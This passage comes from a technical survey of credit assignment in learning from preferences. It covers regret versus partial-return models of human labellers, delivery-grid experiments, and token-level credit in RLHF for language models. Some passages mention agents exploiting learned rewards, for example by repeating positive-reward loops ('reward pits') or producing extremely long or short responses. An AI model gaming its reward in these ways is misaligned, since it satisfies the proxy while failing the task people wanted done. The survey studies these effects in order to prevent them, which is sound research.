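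The labels also helped PAWS. The labeller was the best of the four policies, and it preferred segments whose actions it assigned higher probability. It had produced a quarter of the segments itself, so its labels often picked out its own behaviour. With an effective sample size of 10 per cent, PAWS could get most of its result by finding and copying those segments. The labeller also scored every action, so the experiments had none of the ties that rare rewards cause. The labels can't explain PAWS's lead over CPL, however, since CPL makes the same assumption about how the labeller judges. The test with human labellers still used the same four policies.

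A fairer test would include recordings whose quality changes within a segment, for example by switching from a good policy to a poor one halfway through. The labels would come from people, or from a program that applies the task's own reward, including a sparse one. DPPO would get its unlabelled recordings, and the step-level update would be tuned as carefully as the segment-level one. The test also needs a control that Hejna and colleagues used, which imitates only the best recordings according to the true reward. If PAWS did no better than that control on recordings of steady quality and lost its lead on mixed ones, its gain would come from picking out the best policy's segments.

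## Studies of what human labellers judge

PAWS and CPL assume that a labeller judges how good the actions in a segment were. Most reward models assume instead that the labeller adds up the rewards in the segment. The two assumptions lead to different labels when the consequences of an action arrive after the segment ends, as they often do with delayed rewards. Researchers can test the two assumptions by asking people to compare segments from a task with a known reward.

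### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compared the two assumptions as formulas. For a segment of $n$ steps that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_n$, they are

$$\text{partial return}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t,\qquad \text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Bigl(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V^*(s_n)\Bigr),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. Regret is the best return available at the start, minus the rewards collected, minus the best return still available at the end. It is zero if every action was optimal and positive otherwise. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers $\sigma^1$ has the same form as in the Bradley-Terry model, with lower regret taking the place of higher partial return:

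$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(\text{regret}(\sigma^1)-\text{regret}(\sigma^2)\bigr)}.$$

Suppose an agent on a grid loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so a labeller who adds up rewards has no preference. But the second segment has a regret of 4, because the agent has used two steps and ended up two steps further from the goal. The first segment has a regret of 0, and the regret model predicts that people prefer it 98 per cent of the time.

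Knox and colleagues' other example is a car driving fast near a brick wall. The first segment shows the car heading for the wall and ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape and −100 for a crash. The rewards within the segments add up to 0 and −1, so a labeller who compares these sums favours the car that is about to crash. That car started out safe but can no longer avoid the crash, so its regret is 100. The other car could not have done better than a scrape, so its regret is 0.

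The formula for regret needs a correction when chance affects the outcome. Suppose an agent can decline a gamble and get nothing, or accept it and either win 9 or lose 10 with equal probability. Accepting loses half a point on average, yet an agent that accepts and wins has a regret of −9. Knox and colleagues therefore define regret in general as the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed:

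$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\bigl[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr]=-\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ and then following the best policy. Accepting the gamble now has a regret of 0.5 whether the agent wins or loses. When every action has only one possible outcome, the two formulas agree.

The regret model and the partial return model make the same predictions if both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the episode and involve no chance. They differ most for short segments that end long before the reward arrives. With sparse rewards, regret can separate segments that partial return cannot, but how clearly depends on how much delay lowers the return. Suppose a goal worth 1 is 200 steps away and all other rewards are zero. The agent heads straight for the goal in one 25-step segment and straight away from it in another. With no discounting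 and no time limit, both segments have zero regret, because the agent can still reach the goal later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second segment has a regret of about 0.05, so the model predicts that people prefer the first only 51 per cent of the time. If each step also carries a penalty of 1 and there is no discounting, the second segment's regret is 50 and the model predicts that people almost always prefer the first. A person watching the two segments would probably prefer the first in every case, which suggests that people judge progress more than they calculate regret.

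### What unlimited labels would reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked what could be learned if labellers followed each model exactly and compared every possible pair of segments of a given length infinitely often. They call a model identifiable if, for any task and segment length, every reward function that best fits these labels has the same optimal policies as the true reward function.

They proved that the regret model is identifiable, whether or not labellers make random errors. Only segments containing nothing but optimal actions have zero regret, so they rank highest in the ranking that the labels imply. Together, these segments show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that produces the same ranking must therefore have the same optimal policies.

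The partial return model is not identifiable in general. Knox and colleagues give three situations in which it fails:

1. **The labeller never errs.** In the gamble, a perfect labeller who adds up rewards gives the same answers whether the prize is 9 or 11, but accepting is the better choice only if it is 11. The problem also arises without chance. Suppose an agent can quit at a cost of 10 or reach the exit in two steps. If each step costs 4, walking is better, and if each step costs 6, quitting is better. With one-step segments, a perfect labeller prefers a walking step to quitting in both cases.
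2. **Episodes vary in length.** A constant added to every reward can then change the best policy, and comparisons between segments of equal length cannot detect it.
3. **Segments are one step long.** The discount factor then has no effect on partial return, so the labels cannot reveal it. The factor can decide which policy is best, since a reward of 2 after ten steps beats a reward of 1 now if the factor is 0.99, but not if it is 0.9.

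Skalse and colleagues' positive result for partial return relies on a labeller who makes errors and compares segments of different lengths, so it doesn't conflict with the first two failures. Real labellers make errors, so the first failure matters less in practice. The second matters in any task where reaching the goal ends the episode. Knox and colleagues report that in such tasks the partial return model did catastrophically badly with both synthetic and human labels unless they added a workaround.

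The regret model is identifiable, but to rank segments by regret, labellers have to know which actions are optimal, including those whose rewards come much later. Their labels contain more information than partial return labels because the labellers have already assigned credit over the episode.

### The delivery experiment

To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants compared paths of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching the destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ended the episode. It lost 1 point for each move on white road and 2 for each move on brick, gained 1 for a coin, and lost 1 for a roadblock.

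Participants learned these values as dollar amounts and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of paths. The researchers excluded people who did poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The grid made bad driving easy to spot but the best route hard to find from most squares, which should put the regret model at a disadvantage.

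Knox and colleagues first looked at pairs of paths whose partial returns differed by the same amount, so that partial return could not explain differences in the answers. People still tended to prefer the path that improved the van's prospects more from start to end, with rank correlations of at least 0.3.

They then used each model to predict the answers from the true reward, fitting only the reward's scale. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the regret model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 57 per cent, against 54 per cent for partial return. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under either model. Even so, the regret model explained only a small part of people's choices, so the result shows only that it is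 the better of the two models.

Learning a reward with the regret model is harder than with partial return, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ depend on the reward and change at every update. Knox and colleagues avoid solving the task again each time. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of six features, such as coins and brick squares, with weights $w$. Before training, they prepare a set of policies and calculate the total of each feature that each policy would collect from every state. If $\psi^\pi(s)$ lists these totals for policy $\pi$, the value of state $s$ under any weights is approximately

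$$V^*(s)\approx\max_{\pi}\ \psi^{\pi}(s)^\top w,$$

which requires only multiplication and a comparison between policies. In practice they use a smooth version of the maximum. The estimate can only be as good as the best policy in the prepared set, and they acknowledge that choosing this set may be difficult in complex tasks.

In 100 randomly generated grids, each model learned from synthetic labels that followed it exactly. The regret model produced near-optimal policies more often at every data set size, with and without errors in the labels. Near-optimal meant a score above 0.9 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1.

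Knox and colleagues divided the 1,812 human preferences into equal parts and trained the regret and partial return models on each part separately. With about 180 labels or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's average return was almost always higher. With roughly 20 to 90 labels, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial return model's performance, and without that batch its policies did worse than random ones. All the labels came from the same 50 people and the same grid, so the results don't show how much the regret model's advantage would vary between tasks.

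### Close comparisons

People compare two segments less reliably when the segments are close, whatever they are judging. Mu and colleagues measured this with the simulated robots they used to test their method for choosing pairs. Labellers watched pairs of 1.5-second videos and chose the video in each pair that better followed an instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. They labelled 60 pairs for each size of difference in true return, and their choices matched the true reward less often as the difference shrank.

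This pattern fits the Bradley-Terry model better than it fits a constant error rate. It can't show whether people judge by partial return or regret, because a robot that runs faster during a segment usually does better on both. The labellers were the researchers, working from detailed instructions on what to compare when speeds were similar, so other people might make more mistakes.

In a second test, labellers gave 20 answers per training run, with three runs per method. Their answers matched the true reward more often on pairs chosen by Mu and colleagues' method than on pairs chosen by three rival methods. The robots earn reward at every step, so pairs differ in return by varying amounts. In a sparse-reward task, most pairs would have equal returns and a few would differ greatly, and these experiments don't show how people would judge such pairs.

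### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows what a reward model learns if it adds up rewards but people judge by regret. The Bradley-Terry loss fits whatever per-step quantity has a sum that explains people's choices. When they choose by regret, that quantity is the optimal advantage, $A^*$, so the network learns to predict advantages instead of rewards. The reinforcement learning algorithm then treats these advantages as rewards.

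With exact advantages, the mistake doesn't change which policies are optimal. In every state, the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. The highest possible return is therefore 0, and the agent gets it by always choosing an action that is best under the true reward. The discount factor doesn't change this, so the third failure of the partial return model disappears.

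This is a case of potential shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential $\Phi$. The shaped reward is

$$r+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

The average of the first two terms over the possible next states is $Q^*(s,a)$, so the average shaped reward is $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, or $A^*(s,a)$. Knox and colleagues write that Ng, Harada and Russell singled out this potential in their 1999 paper on shaping because it leaves "a particularly easy value function to learn", one that is zero everywhere. In the grid where the true reward is −1 for every move, the agent has to reach the goal before it can tell good moves from bad ones. The advantage is 0 for a move towards the goal and −2 for a move away, so the agent can tell them apart immediately. *RUDDER*'s ideal redistribution also leaves no expected reward for later, but it is based on the agent's current policy instead of the best one.

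Knox and colleagues tested whether learned advantages keep this benefit. In 100 small grids, the standard Q-learning algorithm learned faster from advantages inferred from preferences than from the true reward. The advantages came from 100,000 error-free synthetic labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a few hundred human labels would be enough. If the learned function is an advantage function, reinforcement learning is also unnecessary, because the agent can take the action with the highest advantage in each state. Knox and colleagues prefer this method because training a policy on the learned advantages requires more experience and can introduce errors.

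Those errors arise because the learned value of the best action in a state may be above or below 0. They add up over a loop, which is a stretch of behaviour that ends in the state where it began. If a loop has a positive total, an undiscounted agent can repeat it forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even when it would do better to continue. Exact advantages can't produce a loop with a positive total, because none of them is positive.

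Knox and colleagues compared an agent that used the learned values as rewards with one that took the highest-valued action in each state. In 1,005 of 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, the two performed equally well. In 73 of the other 75 runs, the highest loop total predicted which one did better. In the remaining two, both agents were near-optimal. What makes the highest total positive or negative in a given task is still unknown.

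A partial remedy is to add steps with a reward of 0 after the end of an episode to the segments that people compare, which gives the learned values a fixed reference point. In 30 grids, this brought the highest value in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. What people reward in games also differs from the exact advantages. Approval of progress helped in Enduro, but elsewhere it led to "reward pits", which behave like loops with a positive total reward. Punishment for deaths made the agent passive in Montezuma's Revenge.

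### Teaching people how to judge

Instead of fitting the model to the labeller, researchers can try to fit the labeller to the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways of doing this, mostly on the delivery grid:

- They showed people each segment's partial return or regret next to the video. Nobody could do this in practice, because it requires the true reward.
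- They taught people to calculate partial return or regret, with worked examples and practice. In a variant, people learned this on the delivery grid and then compared paths of a spaceship in a new grid with different rewards.
- They changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage regret they asked which one "reflects better decision-making".

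They also tested the question on a grid with tunnels that send the van to a random place. There they added a third way of judging, the change in expected return, which is the first regret formula with the sign reversed. It counts both luck and the value of where the segment ends. The question used for this judgement was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

The table compares each group with an untrained control group. The third column shows whether the group's labels fitted the target model significantly better. The last column shows whether the learned rewards led to near-optimal policies more often, which the researchers judged from graphs.

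| Method and target | People per group | Labels moved towards target | Better policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown, partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Numbers shown, regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training then new grid, partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training then new grid, regret | 10 | No | Yes |
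| Question, partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Question, regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question with tunnels, change in expected return | 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Question with tunnels, regret | 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Training people to judge by partial return changed their labels as intended but led to worse policies on the delivery grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the partial return model's identifiability problems. Getting labels to fit the model better is not enough if the model leaves the best policy undetermined.

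Regret training had no effect on the labels in the new grid, perhaps because it was tiring. On a scale of 1 to 7, people who had learned regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, while people who had learned partial return rated it at 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to calculate what they had been taught, but they agreed more often that it identified the better path (6.6 against 4.8). In the new grid, the untrained group's labels fitted regret better than the trained group's labels fitted partial return. People may already judge by something close to regret, so training them in it may change their labels little.

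The way the researchers excluded participants and tested for significance weakens these results. They excluded people who misunderstood the task and recruited replacements. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. In the question experiment, they excluded 33 of 60 people. The significance tests treated the labels as independent, although each group's 450 to 500 labels came from nine or ten people.

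In earlier experiments, Christiano and colleagues told labellers to judge only what happens in the segment. This instruction resembles the question about immediate outcomes, so it may have moved labellers towards judging by partial return.

### What labellers have to recognise

These studies of regret used grids small enough to see at a glance, with the destination visible. Participants learned the reward values before judging anything. People labelling a real robot's behaviour have no such values to use, and researchers can't check their answers against any.

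Regret labels are most useful when rewards are delayed, but this is also when people find it hardest to judge whether an action was good. In chess, every move except the last earns no reward, so a labeller who adds up rewards calls almost every pair of segments a tie. A strong player can still tell which segment improved the position. A beginner may prefer the segment that wins a pawn, even if it loses the game 30 moves later. If beginners consistently make this mistake, the reward model learns it, and more of their labels only make the model more confident in it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that people judge by regret holds less well when people have less expertise, and expect people to deviate from any simple model, including theirs.

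Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting some partial return labels and some regret labels, though they have not yet tested the idea. In a lottery, partial return labels show that winning is better than losing, and regret labels show that buying the ticket was a mistake. A learner with both could use judgements of outcomes, which need little expertise, to check judgements of decisions, which need much more.

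## Language models, where one judgement covers a whole response

People who label text for a language model usually choose the better of two complete answers to the same prompt. Each answer is a whole episode, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most preference training of language models treats it as a single decision, which removes the difference between judging by partial return and by regret. The credit problem remains, because an answer may contain hundreds of words and the label records only that it was better overall.

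### One score at the last token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment in language models, Zhang (2026) gives about 500 tokens as the usual length of a response in early preference training.

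The reward model takes the prompt and the complete response and outputs one score. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the difference between two scores instead of the difference between two sums. As with segments, the labels determine the scores only up to an added constant. Since the two responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, this constant can differ between prompts, so an answer that scores 2 on one prompt may be worse than one that scores 1 on another.

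The standard algorithm for training on these scores is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. PPO needs a reward for every token. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, describe how the common open-source programs supply one. For token $h$ of a response with $H$ tokens, the reward is

$$r_h=\begin{cases}-\beta\log\dfrac{\pi(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})} & \text{if } h<H,\\[2ex] R(x,y)-\beta\log\dfrac{\pi(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h\mid x,y_{<h})} & \text{if } h=H,\end{cases}$$

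where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<h}$ the text written before token $h$, $\pi$ the current policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before preference training, and $R$ the reward model's score. The logarithm is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and every token carries it. The score arrives only at the last token, so the first token of a 500-token answer waits 499 steps for it.

Researchers often call this reward sparse, which is accurate within one response. But every response ends with a score, so the model's feedback is delayed without creating the exploration problem seen in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents went through whole runs without feedback.

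*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, compares judging a whole response at once to a bandit problem, in which each decision is rewarded immediately and has no effect on the next. If the whole response counts as one decision, the reward isn't delayed, but the model has to choose among all the texts it could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible texts of 500 tokens.

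### Passing the score back through a value network

PPO divides the score among the tokens with a value network, a second network that reads an unfinished response and predicts what it will earn. The credit for token $t$ is a weighted sum of changes in that prediction:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})-\hat V(s_t).$$

The discount factor γ is usually 1 for text, so delay alone does not reduce the reward. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes in estimated value count.

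Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the model's four-sentence answer scores −0.6. For simplicity, the table treats each sentence as one token and leaves out the drift penalty. The value network predicts well in the two middle columns, but in the last two it predicts 0.4 whatever the text.

| Sentence | Good prediction before it | λ = 0, good predictions | λ = 1, good predictions | λ = 0, constant prediction | λ = 1, constant prediction |
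|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot the stain. | 0.4 | +0.1 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Rinse it in cold water. | 0.5 | +0.1 | −1.1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Boil the jumper for an hour. | 0.6 | −1.1 | −1.2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Leave it to dry. | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

With λ = 0, the boiling gets the blame if the predictions are good, but the harmless last sentence gets all of it if the prediction is constant. Setting λ to 1 protects against such errors, because the credit becomes the actual final score minus the prediction at that point. But the two sensible opening sentences then get about as much blame as the boiling.

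*TPPO* (2026) also uses λ = 1 when comparing a value network with direct estimates. At this setting, the score is the same for every token, so any difference in credit between two tokens of a response comes from the value network. At λ = 0.95, another common setting, a change in the prediction 100 tokens later has 0.6 per cent of its full weight, so the score affects the credit for early tokens in a long answer almost entirely through the network's predictions. At both settings, how well PPO can divide the credit depends on the quality of those predictions.

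### How good the value estimates are

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained two language models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on maths problems. A response scored 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 if not. Because the reward was known, a faulty reward model couldn't have caused any failure.

At each reasoning step, they had the model finish the solution 256 times and took the share of correct answers as the step's true value, with a standard error of at most 3 percentage points. They counted the value network's prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that share. For the larger model on competition problems, the network's accuracy started low and climbed to 65 per cent. They also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the network gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did so about one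 time in five, the rate expected by chance.

The usual diagnostic is explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that the network's predictions account for. It was 0.7 to 0.9, which normally counts as healthy, but a network can reach that range by recognising easy problems. If half the problems have a success rate of 0.9 and half a rate of 0.1, and single steps move the rate up or down by 0.1, then a network that sees only the difficulty explains 94 per cent of the variance but can't rank two steps in the same problem.

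The errors grew towards the end. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the network memorises the openings of solutions, which resemble its training data, and performs poorly on the more varied text that follows.

Their remedy relies on the fact that text generation, unlike most simulated tasks, can restart from any point, because the state is only text. At the start of each reasoning step, their program feeds the unfinished solution back to the model, lets it write nine endings and takes their average score as the value. All tokens within a step share the same credit. In one problem the model had to find $g(4)$, given $f(x)=2x-3$ and $g(f(x))=5-4x$. It wrote that it needed $f(4)$, when it needed the $x$ for which $f(x)=4$. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.6 at that sentence, and every later step got zero credit because the answer was already lost. Most steps in the sampled solutions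 had little or no effect on the chance of success.

Kazemnejad and colleagues changed only PPO's value estimates and kept even the settings they had tuned for PPO. The new version, VinePPO, had higher test accuracy than PPO with both models on both problem sets, and its lead was larger on the harder set. Each update took up to five times as long for the small model and twice as long for the large one. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time with the small model, and in about a third of the updates and two thirds of the time with the large one.

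This is the clearest evidence that credit assignment limits the training of language models, but it applies only partly to learning from preferences. Replacing the correctness check with a reward model would give accurate estimates of a score that may be wrong. Estimates from nine endings are also noisy, with a standard error of up to 17 percentage points. In one solution, two correct lines of algebra received −0.3 and +0.4, which could be due to chance. Zhang adds that feeding text back to a model doesn't restore its exact internal state, which is another source of noise.

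Zhang also defines the credit for a step by comparing the expected outcome after the step the model took with the expected outcome after a stated alternative, everything else being equal. The credit therefore depends on the alternative. Value networks, and reward models that score single reasoning steps, are only proxies for this quantity until someone checks them against actual continuations.

### Direct preference optimisation and the sum over tokens

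Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops both the reward model and the value network. It trains the language model on the comparisons, much as CPL trains a robot's policy. DPO takes the score of a response to be β times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become since training began. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the score is a sum:

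$$\text{score}(x,y)=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

DPO puts the difference between two such scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then gives equal weight to every token in a response, as with the steps of a segment, pushing up the probability of each token in the preferred response and pushing down that of each token in the rejected one.

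Unlike segments of robot behaviour, two answers from a language model can begin by passing through identical states. Take the answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a city of about half a million people" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a city of about five million people". The texts are identical up to the word "is", so the upward push on the first answer and the downward push on the second cancel exactly there. From the next word on, training raises every token in the first answer and lowers every token in the second, including those in a true statement about Sydney. Two answers that the model wrote independently usually diverge within a few words, and then nearly every token is raised or lowered.

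With unlimited labels the ambiguity would disappear. The derivation by Zhong and colleagues implies that for the ideal policy under the drift penalty, $\pi^*$, each token's term is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}=r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t),$$

where $V^*$ is the best value that a policy can reach from a state after paying the drift penalty. This is potential shaping again. Before the last token $r$ is zero, so each token gets exactly the rise or fall in the value still within reach, and the term for "Boil" would be strongly negative. A DPO model trained on a finite set of comparisons has only two things that push it towards this solution: the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and the network treats similar contexts alike.

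### Using the token terms as rewards

Zhong and colleagues use those terms anyway in Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which trains a DPO model and then runs PPO with $\beta_1\log(\pi_{\text{dpo}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward for each token, alongside the usual drift penalty. The last token's reward also includes the score from an ordinary reward model.

They trained Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses. The table gives win rates in per cent on two benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers. The win rates are corrected for the judge's bias towards long or heavily formatted text.

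| Method | What receives the signal | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | Whole response | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| Token-level variant of DPO | Tokens | 20.1 | 13.2 |
| SimPO, another variant of DPO | Whole response | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| PPO | Last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | Every token, plus the last | 27.0 | 20.3 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on one benchmark and 4.1 on the other, and it matched PPO with an eighth of the data. However, RTO both assigns credit more finely than PPO and learns from two reward signals, the DPO model's and the reward model's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of finer credit. Zhong and colleagues cite evidence that combining rewards makes them harder to exploit. SimPO came within 1.5 points of RTO on AlpacaEval 2 without finer credit, though it was far behind on Arena-Hard. The token-level variant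 of DPO beat plain DPO on one benchmark and tied with it on the other.

Without the extra score on the last token, according to Zhong and colleagues, responses can become extremely long or extremely short. A reward for every token brings back the problem of the undetermined constant in episodes of varying length. If the learned token rewards are too high by 0.01 on average, a response gains 5 points by running 500 tokens longer. With a single score at the end, there is no such gain unless the reward model gives long answers higher scores.

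### Attention, macro actions and sentences

To assign credit more finely, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected more detailed feedback from people and trained several reward models for different goals, whose scores they combined in a weighted sum. Most later methods start from ordinary comparisons of whole responses. Chan and colleagues (2024) spread the reward model's score over the tokens according to the model's attention weights, which adds almost no computation. TLCR, by Yoon and colleagues (2024), trains an additional network to give each token a reward. MA-RLHF, by Chai and colleagues (2024), makes credit coarser by grouping tokens into larger "macro actions", so that fewer decisions separate an early choice from the score. With groups of five, a 500-token response has 100 decisions.

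SCAR, by Cao and colleagues (2025), divides a response's score among its parts using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Each part gets the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the parts could be added. If an answer scores 0.2 with only its first sentence, 0.5 with only its second and 1.0 with both, the first sentence adds 0.2 on its own or 0.5 after the second, so it gets 0.35. The second adds 0.5 on its own or 0.8 after the first, so it gets 0.65.

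Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, doubt that finer is better. They argue that people judge text by its claims, its tone and whether it follows the instruction, which are properties of sentences, and that labels on whole responses are too noisy to support a reward for each token. Their own method divides the score in two stages:

1. **Among sentences.** The program replaces each sentence with several alternatives and records how the reward model's score changes. A regression turns these changes into a vector for each sentence that shows how strongly its meaning affects the score. A bargaining formula turns the vectors into shares that add up to the whole score.
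2. **Within sentences.** A small network gives every token a positive weight. The weights adjust the PPO advantage, but only within fixed limits.

The bargaining formula keeps one sentence from receiving all the credit. If two sentences affect the score independently and one has twice the influence of the other, it gives the stronger one two thirds of the credit and the other one third. A rule that squared each sentence's influence would give them 80 and 20 per cent.

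Under the formulas, though, a sentence's influence counts the same whether it helps or harms the answer. If an otherwise excellent answer includes the advice to boil the jumper, that sentence probably has the most influence on the score. If the answer still scores above average, the method would then reward the bad advice most. All shares and weights are positive, so sentences in the same answer can't receive credit of opposite signs. Hindsight PRIOR's targets have the same limit.

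### Results with sentence and token credit

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared its answers with those of a model trained by standard PPO with a single score.

| Credit | Wins against standard PPO | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence shares only | 48.5% | 39.1% | 12.4% |
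| Token weights only | 51.4% | 38.8% | 9.8% |
| Both stages | 53.3% | 38.3% | 8.4% |

All three beat the single score, so assigning credit more finely helped. But token weights alone did slightly better than sentence shares alone, which casts doubt on the argument that the sentence is the right unit. The lead over rival methods was smaller. The two-stage method won 51.5 per cent of comparisons with Chan's attention method and lost 38.0, and it won about 48 per cent against SCAR and lost 43.1. It was almost level with SCAR when a larger reward model acted as judge. It sometimes lost on prompts from other collections, for example to SCAR on prompts meant to elicit harmful answers (44.4 against 49.6 per cent).

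Finer credit also made training easier to destabilise. Late in training, the model with token weights only had drifted furthest from its starting point, at 0.0090 on the drift penalty's measure, against 0.0052 for standard PPO and 0.0062 for sentence shares only. When Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate to about three times its normal value, the attention method and SCAR both collapsed. Their training reward fell below zero and stayed there for much of the run while the models kept drifting. Both versions of the two-stage method avoided the collapse. Chen and colleagues present this test as a single illustrative run, and attribute the collapse to noise in the reward model's score, which finer methods concentrate on a few tokens.

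They also attribute unstable training to the single score, but their measurements give this less support. With the two-stage method, the objective that PPO maximises did change less from step to step, by an average of 0.0010 against 0.0113 for standard PPO in the first 1,000 steps. By steps 5,000 to 6,000, however, the figures were 0.0072 and 0.0111, and the reported spread was larger than the averages throughout. Standard PPO drifted least late in training, and it was among the methods that drifted least in the tests with higher learning rates. The finer methods gave better answers in these experiments, but with more drift.

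The two-stage method is also slower than standard PPO, taking 21.2 seconds per update compared with 11.7. Updates took 13.2 seconds with attention weights and 27.0 with SCAR. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a score can't correct a reward model that is wrong, and that sentences are a poor unit for proofs and computer code, where correctness depends on how the steps fit together.

### Why a single score often works

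In theory, learning from a single score per response can take an impractical number of tries. Zhong and colleagues consider a learner that searches for the best response of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$. With only a score for the whole response, it may have to try all $A^H$ possible responses. With a reward for every token, it needs at most $A^{\xi+1}$ tries, where $\xi$ is small if the best response is already fairly probable under an ideal policy. With two possible tokens, three positions and $\xi = 1$, that is 8 tries compared with 4. Real training needs far fewer than $A^H$ tries because that figure applies to a learner that can't generalise from one response to another and starts with no information about which responses are likely to be good.

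A pretrained model already writes mostly sensible answers, and comparing several of them does much of the work of credit assignment. Many recent methods drop the value network altogether and use the rule that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J\approx\bigl(R(x,y)-b(x)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The baseline $b(x)$ is typically the average score of several responses to the same prompt, and every token in a response gets the same credit. GRPO, a widely used version, also divides this credit by the standard deviation of the scores.

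Suppose the model writes eight answers about the wine stain, all beginning "Blot the stain." Three advise boiling and score −0.6, and the other five score 0.6. The average is 0.15, and subtracting it gives each token −0.75 in the bad answers and +0.45 in the good ones. These values cancel for the shared opening, because three times −0.75 plus five times +0.45 is zero. The word "Boil" appears only in the three bad answers, so it becomes less likely. Harmless sentences after it also become less likely, but mainly in texts that have already recommended boiling, which the model will now rarely write. Subtracting the average also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores.

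The cancelling is exact only for wording that the answers share from the start. Elsewhere it depends on how many choices both vary between the answers and affect the score. In experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues, most reasoning steps didn't affect the score. A response of 500 tokens with five consequential choices behaves more like a task with five steps than one with 500. In the model of button presses, a task with five steps needs 16 episodes and one with 500 needs 1,996. PPO also pools many responses in each update, 512 in the experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues.

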